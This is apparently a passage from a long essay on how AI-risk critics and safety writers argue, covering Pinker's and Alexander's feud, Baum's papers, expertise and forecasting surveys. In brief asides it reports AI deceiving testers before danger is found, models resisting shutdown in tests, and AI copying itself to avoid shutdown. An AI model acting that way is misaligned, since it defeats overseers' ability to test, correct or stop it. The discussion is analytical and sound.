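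Graves argued that once you have heard the arguments, it no longer matters whether AI risk looks crankish. Graves added that AI risk looks respectable anyway, and listed ten well-known researchers in a footnote. This is a fair answer to the claim that only cranks are worried, but it doesn't address any of the other 21 objections.

One reader of Cegłowski's talk suggested testing critics by asking whether the speaker would have given the same talk if Bostrom had been in the audience, with an hour to prepare a response. This is a good test, and replies to critics should have to pass it too.

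### Parodies, prepared answers and catalogues

In his 2018 post *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, Alexander answered Chiang mostly with parodies, such as one about physicists and black holes. Anyone can follow a parody without technical knowledge, but it persuades only people who already accept that the two cases are alike. One reader called the method "reframe, then tear down" and said it works equally well against true beliefs. Another replied that the post dissected an argument's logic and didn't need outside evidence.

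Critics use ridicule at least as freely as AI safety writers do. Cegłowski's robot comedian and Greenwood's superintelligent dogs are both parodies, and neither author says which step of the superintelligence argument the parody is meant to refute.

Prepared answer pages are less entertaining but more useful to a newcomer. Alexander wrote an early one in 2016, the *Superintelligence FAQ*, and linked to it when readers said he hadn't dealt with Chiang's arguments about the machine. Its second question is whether anyone in the real world thinks about superintelligence, since it sounds a lot like science fiction. The answer begins with Google's purchase of the AI company DeepMind for $400 million and the beliefs of Shane Legg, a DeepMind founder. This shows that serious people think about superintelligence, but not that they are right, which is what someone who says "science fiction" usually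 doubts.

Prepared answers also go out of date. The FAQ now carries an editor's note that it is several years old and leaves out systems like GPT-4. Yudkowsky and Soares used the same format on a larger scale for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They kept the book short and put their answers to likely objections in an online supplement, arranged by chapter. They can add answers as new objections appear, but a reader who has only the book may think they had no reply.

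In 2015, Kaj Sotala and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy published a long survey of proposals for dealing with the dangers of advanced AI. They included the main objections as versions of a single proposal, to do nothing. People might favour doing nothing because they think such machines are too far off, the risk is small, or it would be fine for machines to replace us. This approach is unusually neutral because it treats each objection as a policy whose benefits and drawbacks can be compared with those of the others.

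Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy were less neutral in their 2023 survey of AI risk scepticism, which sorted objections by the kind of mistaken thinking they supposedly involved. Such a catalogue can be a good guide to common errors, but it has no category for correct objections. Yampolskiy has also argued that the strongest reply to sceptics may be that somebody could build a malevolent AI on purpose. This answers Pinker's point that engineers need not give machines bad motives, but a critic can accept that malicious people are a danger without accepting that well-meaning engineers might build a dangerous machine.

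### An invitation, and silence

In May 2006 the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, helped organise a Singularity Summit at Stanford University. Kurzweil, Bostrom and Yudkowsky spoke, as did two writers from outside the field who had little sympathy for the idea of a singularity, Cory Doctorow and the environmentalist Bill McKibben. Unlike most of the other critics in this dispute, McKibben worried that the technology would work. His 2003 book *Enough* had argued that people should refuse to remake themselves with new technology.

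Inviting critics to an event lets them state their objection in their own words to the people who most need to hear it, but nobody has to answer them afterward. There is little sign that the summit changed Doctorow's mind, since he was recommending Cegłowski's talk ten years later.

Prominent safety researchers mostly did not respond to Chiang's 2021 essay on self-improvement. That is understandable if they thought they had already answered its arguments, since nobody can reply to every magazine article. But many readers of *The New Yorker* have never heard of MIRI, and they probably assumed the researchers had no answer. The commenter Sniffnoy had warned Alexander about this problem in 2018, saying that the replies to Chiang were well known on the blog but that a newcomer who didn't find them in the post might dismiss the post.

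### Baum and the reputations of critics

Seth Baum runs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank that studies threats to civilisation. In 2018 he published two papers about the dispute itself. He explained in *October Newsletter* that the first set out a problem and the second was about solutions.

Baum worried that someone might use doubt about superintelligence as a political tool. Tobacco companies had paid for doubt about whether smoking caused cancer, and he thought AI companies could do the same if regulation threatened their profits. He didn't claim that they had started. In 2018 he found that sceptics were mostly polite, published in journals and ran no advertising campaigns. He also noted that a company might instead express concern about superintelligence to look responsible and avoid regulation, which is a version of the sales-pitch charge Merchant made five years later.

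Both things seem to have happened since. The leading AI companies talk about the danger, and Johnston has described industry insiders and political groups promoting attacks on people who warn about it.

Baum's second paper, *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* (2018), uses Pinker as its main example. Pinker had written, "As far as I know, there are no projects to build an AGI," and had called the concept barely coherent. The first claim was wrong, since a survey had counted 45 such projects, including one at Harvard, Pinker's own university. Baum called the second claim false too, because the idea has a long history, a journal and a professional society. This argument is weak because a field can have all three even if its central concept is incoherent.

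Baum stretched the word "misinformation" even further. Bostrom thinks that a dangerous AI could learn to deceive its testers before they discovered the danger, while Goertzel thinks that an immature AI would reveal the danger before it learned to deceive them. Baum said that one of them must be wrong about any given system, and that the mistaken view would count as misinformation. By that definition, any open scientific debate between incompatible views contains misinformation that nobody can yet identify. But he also said that unsettled cases need more research rather than correction.

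Because people find it hard to forget a false claim even after they accept a correction, Baum preferred to stop false claims from spreading. One way was to put the reputations of people who make them at risk. In an experiment he cites, researchers wrote to a random group of American state legislators to warn them that fact-checkers could damage their reputations, and those legislators then made significantly fewer false statements. Baum suggested that it might be productive to spread the message that "Steven Pinker is unenlightened about AI".

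This might be reasonable for claims anyone can check, like the number of AGI projects, but applying it to arguments would punish people for disagreeing. Baum saw some of the risks, warning that such attacks can ruin a relationship, make the attacker look hostile to free speech, and please a professional contrarian who enjoys a fight.

He also suggested that people may reject the idea of superintelligence because it threatens their self-worth or their belief that humans are in control. This is plausible, but Chiang made the same kind of guess about technologists, and a hidden motive would no more disprove the doubt than it would the fear of AI.

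### The challenge to Pinker

On September 20, 2026, Alexander wrote on X that Pinker had done enough "calling us paranoid and preposterous" and should now defend his position in public against someone who would push back. He offered to debate Pinker anywhere, at any time, with money at stake. In another post that day, he accused Pinker of making or helping to spread personal attacks claiming that people who fear AI do so only because they are male, can't be trusted because they live unconventionally, and deserve to be laughed out of the room.

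Pinker declined six days later in the online magazine *Quillette*. He said he would "delope", a duelling term for firing your pistol into the ground. He argued that formal debates reduce a complicated question to two sides, reward clever put-downs and depend on who happens to be in the audience. He recalled that in the only one he had taken part in, his opponent Malcolm Gladwell opened by calling Pinker's hair effeminate. Pinker apologised for any accidental offence, praised Alexander's integrity and said he had never called him names. He still thought most of the doom scenarios were preposterous, but said that attacking an idea isn't the same as attacking a person.

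He also asked why they shouldn't bet on checkable predictions instead of on an audience's opinion. This was probably the best suggestion either man made, because such a bet would have forced each to name something that would surprise him.

Alexander replied on October 6. He agreed that debates are a bad way to find the truth, and joked that he had proposed one only because California law doesn't allow duels. He called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He said he would answer Pinker's four arguments out of obligation, but would rather read Pinker's words aloud on a stage and ask "Really? *Really?*" after each sentence.

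The charge of dishonour combines two complaints. The first is that Pinker kept predicting that AI would stop improving and never admitted that he had been wrong. The record supports much of this, though repeated mistakes show poor judgement and would be dishonourable only if he refused to admit them. The second is about personal attacks. The two men were partly arguing about different things, since Alexander's accusation covered what Pinker had shared as well as what he had written. Pinker's distinction between ideas and people is a good defence of the word "preposterous", but it wouldn't justify sharing a post about someone's private life.

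Pinker's answer, which *Quillette* estimated would take 52 minutes to read, appeared on November 23. Pinker used Alexander's "Really? Really?" as the heading of the first part and put the ending of *AI 2027* underneath, directing at Alexander's own scenario the disbelief Alexander had meant for Pinker. Pinker dismissed numerical estimates of doom as "moods with decimal points", a phrase that Robbins picked out four days later.

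In a satire written as Ayn Rand, Robbins declared Pinker the winner over Alexander by two and a half points to one, after deducting half a point from Pinker for taking fifty pages to say that intelligence is a mechanism. The score is a joke, but Robbins also makes the serious observation that the two men agree more than they admit. Both think that AI is dangerous and that governments should regulate it. Robbins adds that neither wants a ban, but later says that Alexander sees a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours as one of only two acceptable futures. The two men seem to agree more about rules for the near future than about where AI is heading.

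Robbins thought the public would see a frightened man and a calm man and have little idea what they were arguing about. That was a real drawback of how the quarrel went. Alexander had answered Pinker's first argument, about whether intelligence can keep rising, with reasons and evidence, but a challenge to a duel is easier to remember. Shermer released a podcast with Pinker on the day Robbins's satire appeared, so Pinker did discuss his position at length in public, though not with Alexander.

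### Who changed their minds

The table lists the main exchanges between outside critics and people who take the danger seriously. The third column shows whether each reply was object-level, meaning that it addressed the risk itself.

| Critic and year | Who replied | Was the reply object-level? | Did either side move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stross, 2011 | Hanson and Stross's readers | Partly | No sign of it |
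| Cegłowski, 2016 | Graves, for MIRI, 2017 | Yes, on about half the points | Graves granted several points |
| Chiang, 2017 | Alexander, 2018 | Hardly | Chiang later wrote more about how companies use AI |
| Pinker, 2018 | Torres, 2018 | Yes | Torres later turned against the safety movement |
| Chiang, 2021 | Little-known bloggers | Yes | No sign of it |
| Pinker and Hofstadter, 2022 | Aaronson and Alexander | Yes | Hofstadter, by 2023 |
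| Merchant and others, 2023–2026 | Alexander, 2026 | No, because the charge was about motives | No sign of it |
| Pinker, 2026 | Alexander, 2026 | Yes, along with an attack on Pinker's conduct | Only on the value of public debates |

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist who won a Pulitzer Prize for *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, is the best-known person to have changed his mind. In June 2022 he wrote in *The Economist* about asking GPT-3 nonsense questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge was carried across Egypt for the second time. GPT-3 answered October 2016. He concluded from such answers that it had no idea what it was talking about. A year later he said in a podcast interview that some of his core beliefs were collapsing and that he expected AI to eclipse humanity soon. He had thought that real thinking required a system that loops back on itself, and was shocked at how much a network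 could do with signals passing in only one direction.

Hofstadter's change of view was less sudden than it looked. Aaronson recalls that in the 2022 exchange Hofstadter was already "terrified" of how powerful such systems would become. Part of his earlier fear was that human creativity would prove shallow and easy to copy. He also continued to criticize the systems, complaining in *The Atlantic* in July 2023 that an essay GPT-4 had written in his name sounded nothing like him.

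Hofstadter seems to have changed his mind because of what AI systems did rather than anything a safety writer said. Pinker saw the same systems and was not persuaded. Hofstadter's change of mind is good evidence that AI progress surprised a thoughtful sceptic, but weaker evidence about extinction, since machines could eclipse people without killing them.

The philosopher Émile Torres moved in the other direction. Torres wrote a detailed rebuttal of the chapter on existential threats in *Enlightenment Now*, which Baum recommended to readers in 2018. By 2024 Torres was a prominent opponent of the movement he had defended in the rebuttal. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) cites a paper by Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru among criticisms that AI safety's ties to effective altruism, longtermism and rationalism shut out other voices. Torres's change of sides doesn't give readers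 who found the rebuttal convincing in 2018 a reason to reject it.

The political writer Richard Hanania also became more sceptical. In *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, he says that conversations with Pinker and Robin Hanson "shifted my views quite a bit". He admits that he happened to know two of the cleverest people who doubt the danger before he began looking into it, and that he might well have gone the other way if he had known two of the cleverest who fear it.

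### Ahmed's study of the field

Scholars have made a complaint similar to Karpf's about people who read the same blogs and go to the same parties. In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (2024), Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues argued that people interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk have merged into a single community, which produces knowledge about AI and recruits new members through the same activities. They studied online forums and career advice, forecasting, research on AI safety, and prize competitions.

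Someone could follow career advice into AI safety without ever having to persuade anyone who starts out unconvinced. They might read a forum post about AI risk, ask an adviser from the same movement what to do, take a job the adviser recommends and then write forum posts themselves. Each step can be sensible and sincere. In an academic journal, by contrast, a hostile reviewer can sometimes block a paper, though reviewers in a small field may also be friends.

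According to a notice for a talk by Ahmed at CITP, this culture fuses moral convictions with claims to knowledge, and understanding it is crucial to evaluating those claims. Understanding the culture certainly helps in deciding how much to rely on the community's word, but it can't show whether a trained model will resist shutdown, which depends on the model.

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) treats the study by Ahmed and colleagues as a reason to change how the field works. It says they observed a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, and a small group with an outsized influence on policy. It proposes that researchers publish the materials behind their results and say how they tried to disprove their own claims, so that outsiders can check them. This is a practical answer to the charge of insularity, because outsiders wouldn't need to trust the community to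 judge its results.

*Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, gives some evidence against the idea that the field thinks alike. Many of the experts held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by an AI with the wrong goals, but the interviewer met more opposition to it than expected and found the field more divided than an outsider might think. Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common this disagreement is. If nine of the 17 had shared an opinion, and they were a random sample, the true share in the field could easily be anywhere from about 30% to 75%. The experts may also share the assumption that an outsider would question first, even if they disagree about a great deal else.

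Insularity may have had benefits too. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* says that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual world, and in doing so shed academia's baggage and perhaps some of its strengths. In the 2000s, few universities would have hired anyone to study superintelligence, so people who wanted to study it had little choice but to work outside academia.

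Relations with the neighbouring field of AI ethics, which studies harms such as discrimination and surveillance, have been especially bad. Häggström (2024) recalls in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* that when Aaronson went to work on safety at OpenAI in 2022, he had only recently learned that the two fields were separate communities and that they "despise each other". But they do sometimes learn from each other. According to *Studying People to Study AI*, AI safety has responded to its critics by taking in broader work on governance and on the safety of whole systems.

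### Objections still without a good answer

Cegłowski's remark about the webcam is stronger now than it was in 2017. Graves's reply depended on people building machines with limited tasks, and he warned that the profit motive might push companies in another direction. It has done so, and companies now compete to sell agents that can take on open-ended work. This doesn't make superintelligence less dangerous, and if anything it supports the people Cegłowski was arguing with. But they can no longer answer him by describing Graves's safer approach, because nobody with a large budget has followed it.

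Nobody has given a good account of where the probabilities of doom come from, a question raised in the description of Shermer's podcast. Carlsmith and a few others have shown their steps, which lets critics see where they disagree, but the number for each step is still a judgement. A safety writer can reasonably say that a government has to act on some estimate, and that refusing to give one usually means acting as if the risk were zero. This is a reason to make estimates but not to trust a particular one, and no one has a record of predicting extinctions that would justify such trust.

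Grace's critics have only partly answered her comparison with corporations. They have named ways an AI might escape the checks that restrain a company, but they haven't shown how much difference this would make against governments, rival companies and other AIs. AI safety writers also haven't fully answered O'Sullivan's claim that talk of extinction draws money and talent away from present harms.

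Critics have ignored good replies as well. Pinker left instrumental convergence out of his 2022 debate with Aaronson, although he had discussed AI risk with Stuart Russell on a podcast two years earlier and had a chance to hear about it then. One reader of the debate partly blamed the safety community, asking what good, widely shared introductions to the idea it had produced.

In 2018 Alexander traced the idea that AI could cause human extinction to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, but in 2026 Ball was still blaming the AI industry for it. Critics also continue to object that machines aren't conscious. *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation* records the standard reply, already old in 2018, that what matters is a machine's capacity to affect the world. Critics who reject this reply could explain how a lack of consciousness would prevent a machine from doing damage.

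## Whether a critic needs technical training

When a critic overlooks a standard reply, people who know the field often conclude that the critic should have stayed out of it. In *Epistemic Trespassing*, the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2019) uses the term "epistemic trespassers" for experts in one field who pass judgment in another without the competence to do so. His first example is Linus Pauling, a Nobel Prize-winning chemist who announced that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. Researchers tested such doses and found that they didn't work, but Pauling accused the medical establishment of fraud.

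Most outside critics of AI risk are trespassing in this sense, and so are most of the people they criticise.

### Knowing a field and talking about it

Ballantyne defines an expert as someone with enough evidence to answer a field's questions reliably and enough skill to interpret that evidence. Someone who notices that they lack either should become less confident, unless they have a good defence. For example, they might know that the other field has nothing useful to offer, as Ballantyne thinks is true of astrology. Their own evidence might already settle the question, or their skills might work just as well in the new field.

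He doubts that many trespassers can use these defences. People are too quick to decide that a field they don't work in is worthless, and if anyone had evidence that settled a question, the experts would probably have stopped arguing about it. Skills do sometimes transfer. In an experiment at a school in Cincinnati, boys fired a BB gun at a target under water, and those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the depth. But going from one shooting task to another is a much smaller step than going from writing novels to judging how neural networks learn.

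Ballantyne objects to people giving confident answers to questions outside their field, but not to their investigating those questions. Chiang's 2021 essay does fairly well by this standard, since he called an intelligence explosion implausible without claiming to have ruled it out. Kelly does worse when he calls "smarter than humans" a meaningless phrase. Yudkowsky and Soares do worse still, because their near-certainty of extinction requires them to be right about engineering, politics and economics at once.

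In *Epistemic trespassing, or epistemic squatting?*, on his blog Noahpinion, Noah Smith, the economics blogger who answered Stross, asked who gets to define the boundaries of expertise. This matters for superintelligence because a small group worked on the subject first and could then treat everyone else as an intruder. Levy and Varley, in *Mind the guardrails*, are also more lenient than Ballantyne, arguing that trespassers have the relevant skills and evidence more often than most philosophers have recognised. But they add that a trespasser must know whom to take seriously and pay close attention to the existing debate. Pinker's neglect of instrumental convergence in 2022 was a failure of this kind, whether or not his conclusion was correct.

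In *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (2002), the sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently with those who do it. Collins himself is a good example of the second kind. He spent many years studying physicists who were looking for gravitational waves. According to a review in American Scientist, he can now pass for an expert when he talks about the subject, though he can't run the experiments or work through the mathematics.

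Most of what people know about other fields falls short of this. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a reader's notes on a later book by the pair, lists several lower levels. Someone with "beer-mat knowledge" can recite how a bishop moves but can't play chess. Popular understanding goes deeper but is reliable only for settled science, which AI risk is not. A person can read the original papers and still not know which ones researchers in the field consider important. This is a particular danger for critics and worriers who learn about AI from papers that people share online for being alarming or funny.

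The idea of interactional expertise can be applied too generously. *On interactional expertise* objects that Collins stretched it until activists, critics, journalists and sociologists all counted as equals, even though spending years among physicists is different from doing a week of interviews. But the idea also gives credit to people without formal qualifications. For example, Collins and Evans re-examined the case of sheep farmers in Cumbria, who had no scientific training but knew things about their land and animals that government scientists studying the fallout from Chernobyl did not. Similarly, the warehouse workers O'Sullivan describes know something about automated management that its programmers may not.

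### Which knowledge each claim needs

Ballantyne calls a question "hybridized" if answering it takes evidence or skills from more than one field. An example is the question of what killed the dinosaurs, which involves palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography. The question of whether AI will destroy humanity is also hybridized, and people on both sides have answered parts of it that lie outside their own fields.

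| Claim | Knowledge it draws on | Someone who works in that area | Someone from outside who has judged it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training can give a model a goal that nobody intended | Machine learning | Hubinger | Pinker |
| A planner with almost any goal has a reason to gain power | Philosophy, decision theory | Bostrom | Konstantinou |
| Companies and governments will fail to restrain a dangerous machine | Political science, economics | Farrell | Yudkowsky |
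| People fear superintelligence because they are projecting | Psychology, psychiatry | Alexander | Chiang |
| The chance of extinction within a decade is above 10% | Forecasting, statistics | Tetlock | Hubinger |

A critic most needs technical knowledge to address the claim about training. Any reader could suspect that the models in Palisade's shutdown tests were confused, but only people who could run the models could check. An outsider can follow that dispute and report it accurately, but will find it hard to add anything.

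Assessing the claim about power takes much less technical training. Omohundro's young nephew could follow the reasoning, and Konstantinou, an English professor, found a real gap in it by thinking about someone crossing the street. On projection, Alexander had the professional training because he is a psychiatrist, though Chiang's readers might have dismissed him as an outsider to AI. Yudkowsky has no degree, but he has spent more than twenty years arguing with researchers about machine goals, so he has at least interactional expertise on that subject, though not on how a parliament would respond to a dangerous machine.

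Training a model also doesn't teach anyone how to estimate the probability of a disaster. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of a die. Suppose you know that one side has a star and two don't, but you haven't seen the other three. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. Either figure can be a sensible answer, depending on what is asked, and the gap between them measures how much you don't know. Most of the uncertainty in AI risk is of this sort, so a single figure such as Hubinger's 10% leaves out useful information about how much is unknown.

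Ballantyne suggests two honest options for a trespasser. One is to learn the other field, as the philosopher Alfred Mele did when scientists claimed to have disproved free will. The other is to answer only the part of the question that belongs to one's own field, conditionally if necessary. Pinker could say that if engineers can choose a machine's motives, nothing about intelligence will make it want to dominate us. He is well qualified to make that claim about psychology, but he would have to leave it to engineers to judge whether they can choose the motives.

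### The philosopher who lost at chess

AI researchers had a famous outside critic long before today's arguments about AI risk. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who then taught at MIT, wrote the report "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence" for the RAND Corporation, and he expanded his case in the 1972 book *What Computers Can't Do*. AI researchers were confident at the time. Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do.

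AI researchers mostly hoped to build intelligent machines by writing down the rules that people follow when they think. Dreyfus, who drew on philosophers such as Martin Heidegger, argued that skilled people mostly don't follow rules. A good driver doesn't consult a list of rules before changing gear, and couldn't write a complete one if asked. Seymour Papert, a leading AI researcher at MIT, replied with a paper subtitled "A Budget of Fallacies". Dreyfus's opponents were delighted when he lost a game of chess to a computer program in 1967.

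Dreyfus was right about the limits of rule-based programs. They kept failing at common sense, Simon's twenty-year prediction did not come true, and the systems that eventually succeeded learned from examples instead of hand-written rules. But Dreyfus also thought that human-like intelligence depended on having a body and growing up among people. Models with neither a body nor an upbringing now write software and prove theorems, so he was too pessimistic about what computers could do.

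Dreyfus is a poor precedent for critics whom experts laugh at, because people remember him for being partly right and nobody keeps a list of the philosophers who were simply wrong about computers. His subject was also closer to his own field than it looked. How people exercise a skill is a question for philosophy and psychology, and the engineers who assumed an answer to it were outside their field too. His case doesn't favour either side of the present dispute, since researchers once laughed at Yudkowsky as well. Dreyfus argued that machines would not become capable, so his partial success has no bearing on whether capable ones would be dangerous.

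### How the outsiders changed places

In 2016, those who feared superintelligence, rather than their critics, looked like outsiders. Oren Etzioni, a well-known AI researcher, published an article in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline to the effect that experts didn't consider superintelligent AI a threat to humanity. He was answering Bostrom, a philosopher, and cited a survey of AI researchers. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the survey covered only when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be a threat.

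According to Dafoe and Russell's reply to Etzioni, 67.5% of the respondents chose "more than 25 years". Etzioni called that "beyond the foreseeable horizon" and concluded that few of them were worried. Russell had given that answer himself, but he was worried. Bostrom also thought that researchers' forecasts gave too little weight to late dates. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited AI researchers about the consequences of human-level AI, and that more than half of those who replied saw at least a 15% chance that it would turn out badly for humanity.

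They were clearly right about the logic, since a person can fear something that is thirty years away. Their own figure needs care, because it combines outcomes that are "on balance bad" with outright catastrophe. Etzioni responded graciously, apologising for quoting an anonymous researcher who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, and said that time would tell about the rest.

Dafoe and Russell also recalled that in 1933 Ernest Rutherford, perhaps the most eminent nuclear physicist alive, dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. The story shows that a great expert can be wrong about the future of his own field, but Szilard was also a physicist, so it isn't evidence that outsiders do better.

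Seven years later, prominent experts had joined the worried side. Asterisk's editors began commissioning an issue about AI in January 2023, expecting to spend it persuading people outside a "small community of professional worriers". By June, Hinton and Bengio had declared themselves worried, and the editors reported, "Our moms are scared." Bostrom's argument had not changed since 2014, but a novelist who could have cited Etzioni when calling it silly in 2016 would now be contradicting two of the people who had invented the technology.

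Anyone who thought in 2016 that the public should listen to computer scientists ought to have become more worried in 2023, and anyone who cites Hinton now should admit that the same appeal to authority once supported the other side. That appeal was never very strong. Hinton and Bengio know as much as anyone about how neural networks learn, but so does LeCun, who disagrees with them. All three are well informed about whether governments would act in time, but they aren't experts on it. Even the editors of Asterisk said they wouldn't ask anyone to believe in the risk on the word of "some computer science professors and tech CEOs".

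### What AI experts know about the argument

Technical training doesn't guarantee that someone has heard the case for AI risk. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with machine learning experience, about two-thirds of them academics. All of them knew what a machine learning algorithm was, but most, like Pinker, were unfamiliar with instrumental convergence: 63% had never heard of it or knew just the name, and only 21% said they knew the idea well or fairly well.

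The respondents tended to see AI either as a tool that people can control or as an agent that they can't, and those who knew the safety literature leaned towards the second view. Of the people who knew about scalable oversight (supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it.

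Field may be right, but people who are already worried have more reason to read about safety, so their worry may be why they know more about it. Some of the links were also weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting the statement that the risks are overstated was 0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. A sceptic could even argue that people worry because they know too little about machine learning, since the most worried respondents knew slightly less than the others about its practical side.

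Field also tested whether reading a short text changes minds, giving each participant one of four at random. Three were warnings, by Russell, the engineer Bill Joy and the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention the danger. None had a statistically significant effect. Only 87 people reached this part, about 22 for each text, so the survey could easily have missed a small effect. It also had a response rate of about 10%, and most of its safety researchers came from the fellowship programme that funded it.

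### Four months of argument, then eight weeks

Months of discussion might do more than a few minutes of reading. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament that tested this from June to October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were specialists in AI or other dangers, and the rest were "superforecasters", who had a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years away. The institute paid participants for being persuasive as well as accurate.

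In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median specialist put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, while the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The two groups disagreed most about AI, and few people had changed their minds by the end of the study. Karger and colleagues suspect that participants were looking for evidence to confirm what they already thought, which is easier when nobody will check the forecast for decades.

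Participants also gave simpler explanations. One recalled waiting more than a week for feedback from teammates who were "mostly anonymous usernames". Half of the specialists dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. About 42% of the specialists had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, so some of the gap between the groups may have come from the communities they belonged to rather than from what they knew.

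The numbers may also depend on how the question is asked. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds ("one in so many") instead of a percentage lowered people's estimates of extinction risk about a millionfold. The effect is probably much smaller among people who work with probabilities, but nobody had measured it in that group when the results came out.

By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's questions. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that AI had advanced faster than either the specialists or the superforecasters expected, and that the superforecasters were further off. In July 2025, for example, AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The specialists had put the chance of this happening so soon at 8.6%, and the superforecasters at 2.3%. This is some of the best evidence that knowing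 the subject helps, at least in forecasting what AI will be able to do. But across all 38 questions the two groups did about equally well, and the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about extinction than the others.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a smaller, more intense version that the institute tried next. In April and May 2023, eleven sceptics and eleven worried people spent eight weeks reading, writing to each other and talking on video calls. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worrier 31. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worriers were all specialists recommended by staff at the foundation that paid for the project and by other effective altruists.

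| Group | Median chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Eleven worriers | 25% | 20% |

A catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. The worriers changed their estimates only modestly, and the sceptics had little to do with it. Six worriers lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had started paying attention after the release of GPT-4.

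Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, which suggests that the critics' disagreement was not just a failure to understand. The groups had different expectations of the world in general. The sceptics started from the fact that it usually changes slowly, while the worriers recalled that large mammals often died out when humans reached a new continent. The worriers also put more trust in arguments with many theoretical steps, whereas the sceptics said they would respond to demonstrations. One of the most useful questions the two groups found was whether testers would report by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to reduce their disagreement by only about a twentieth.

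The two groups disagreed much less when asked about a longer period, the next thousand years. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do humanity severe harm, such as extinction, a huge loss of population or widespread misery, and the worriers gave 40%. Some sceptics thought even a 1% risk was far too high, which would put them on the worried side of most public arguments.

### Nine months of news

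Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has regularly surveyed a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers that 264 experts and superforecasters gave nine months apart. They rated how much AI would matter by 2040 on a scale with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved without anyone arranging a debate. The most likely cause is that both groups had watched nine more months of AI progress, which also seems to be what changed Hofstadter's mind.

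In May and June 2026, the panel also answered questions about harm, because a technology can be important without being dangerous. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance that, if AI matched or surpassed the best humans by 2030, it would cause a catastrophe by 2100 that killed more than a tenth of humanity. The median was 2% if progress was slow.

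The panel also considered a smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster thought this 70% likely and the median expert 62%, while the public put it at 35%. The superforecasters were therefore more worried than the specialists, and the public, which had the least training, was the least worried. But most forecasters had in mind things like a cyberattack or an error in a power grid, and someone could expect one of those within ten years and still agree with Pinker about the paperclip scenario.
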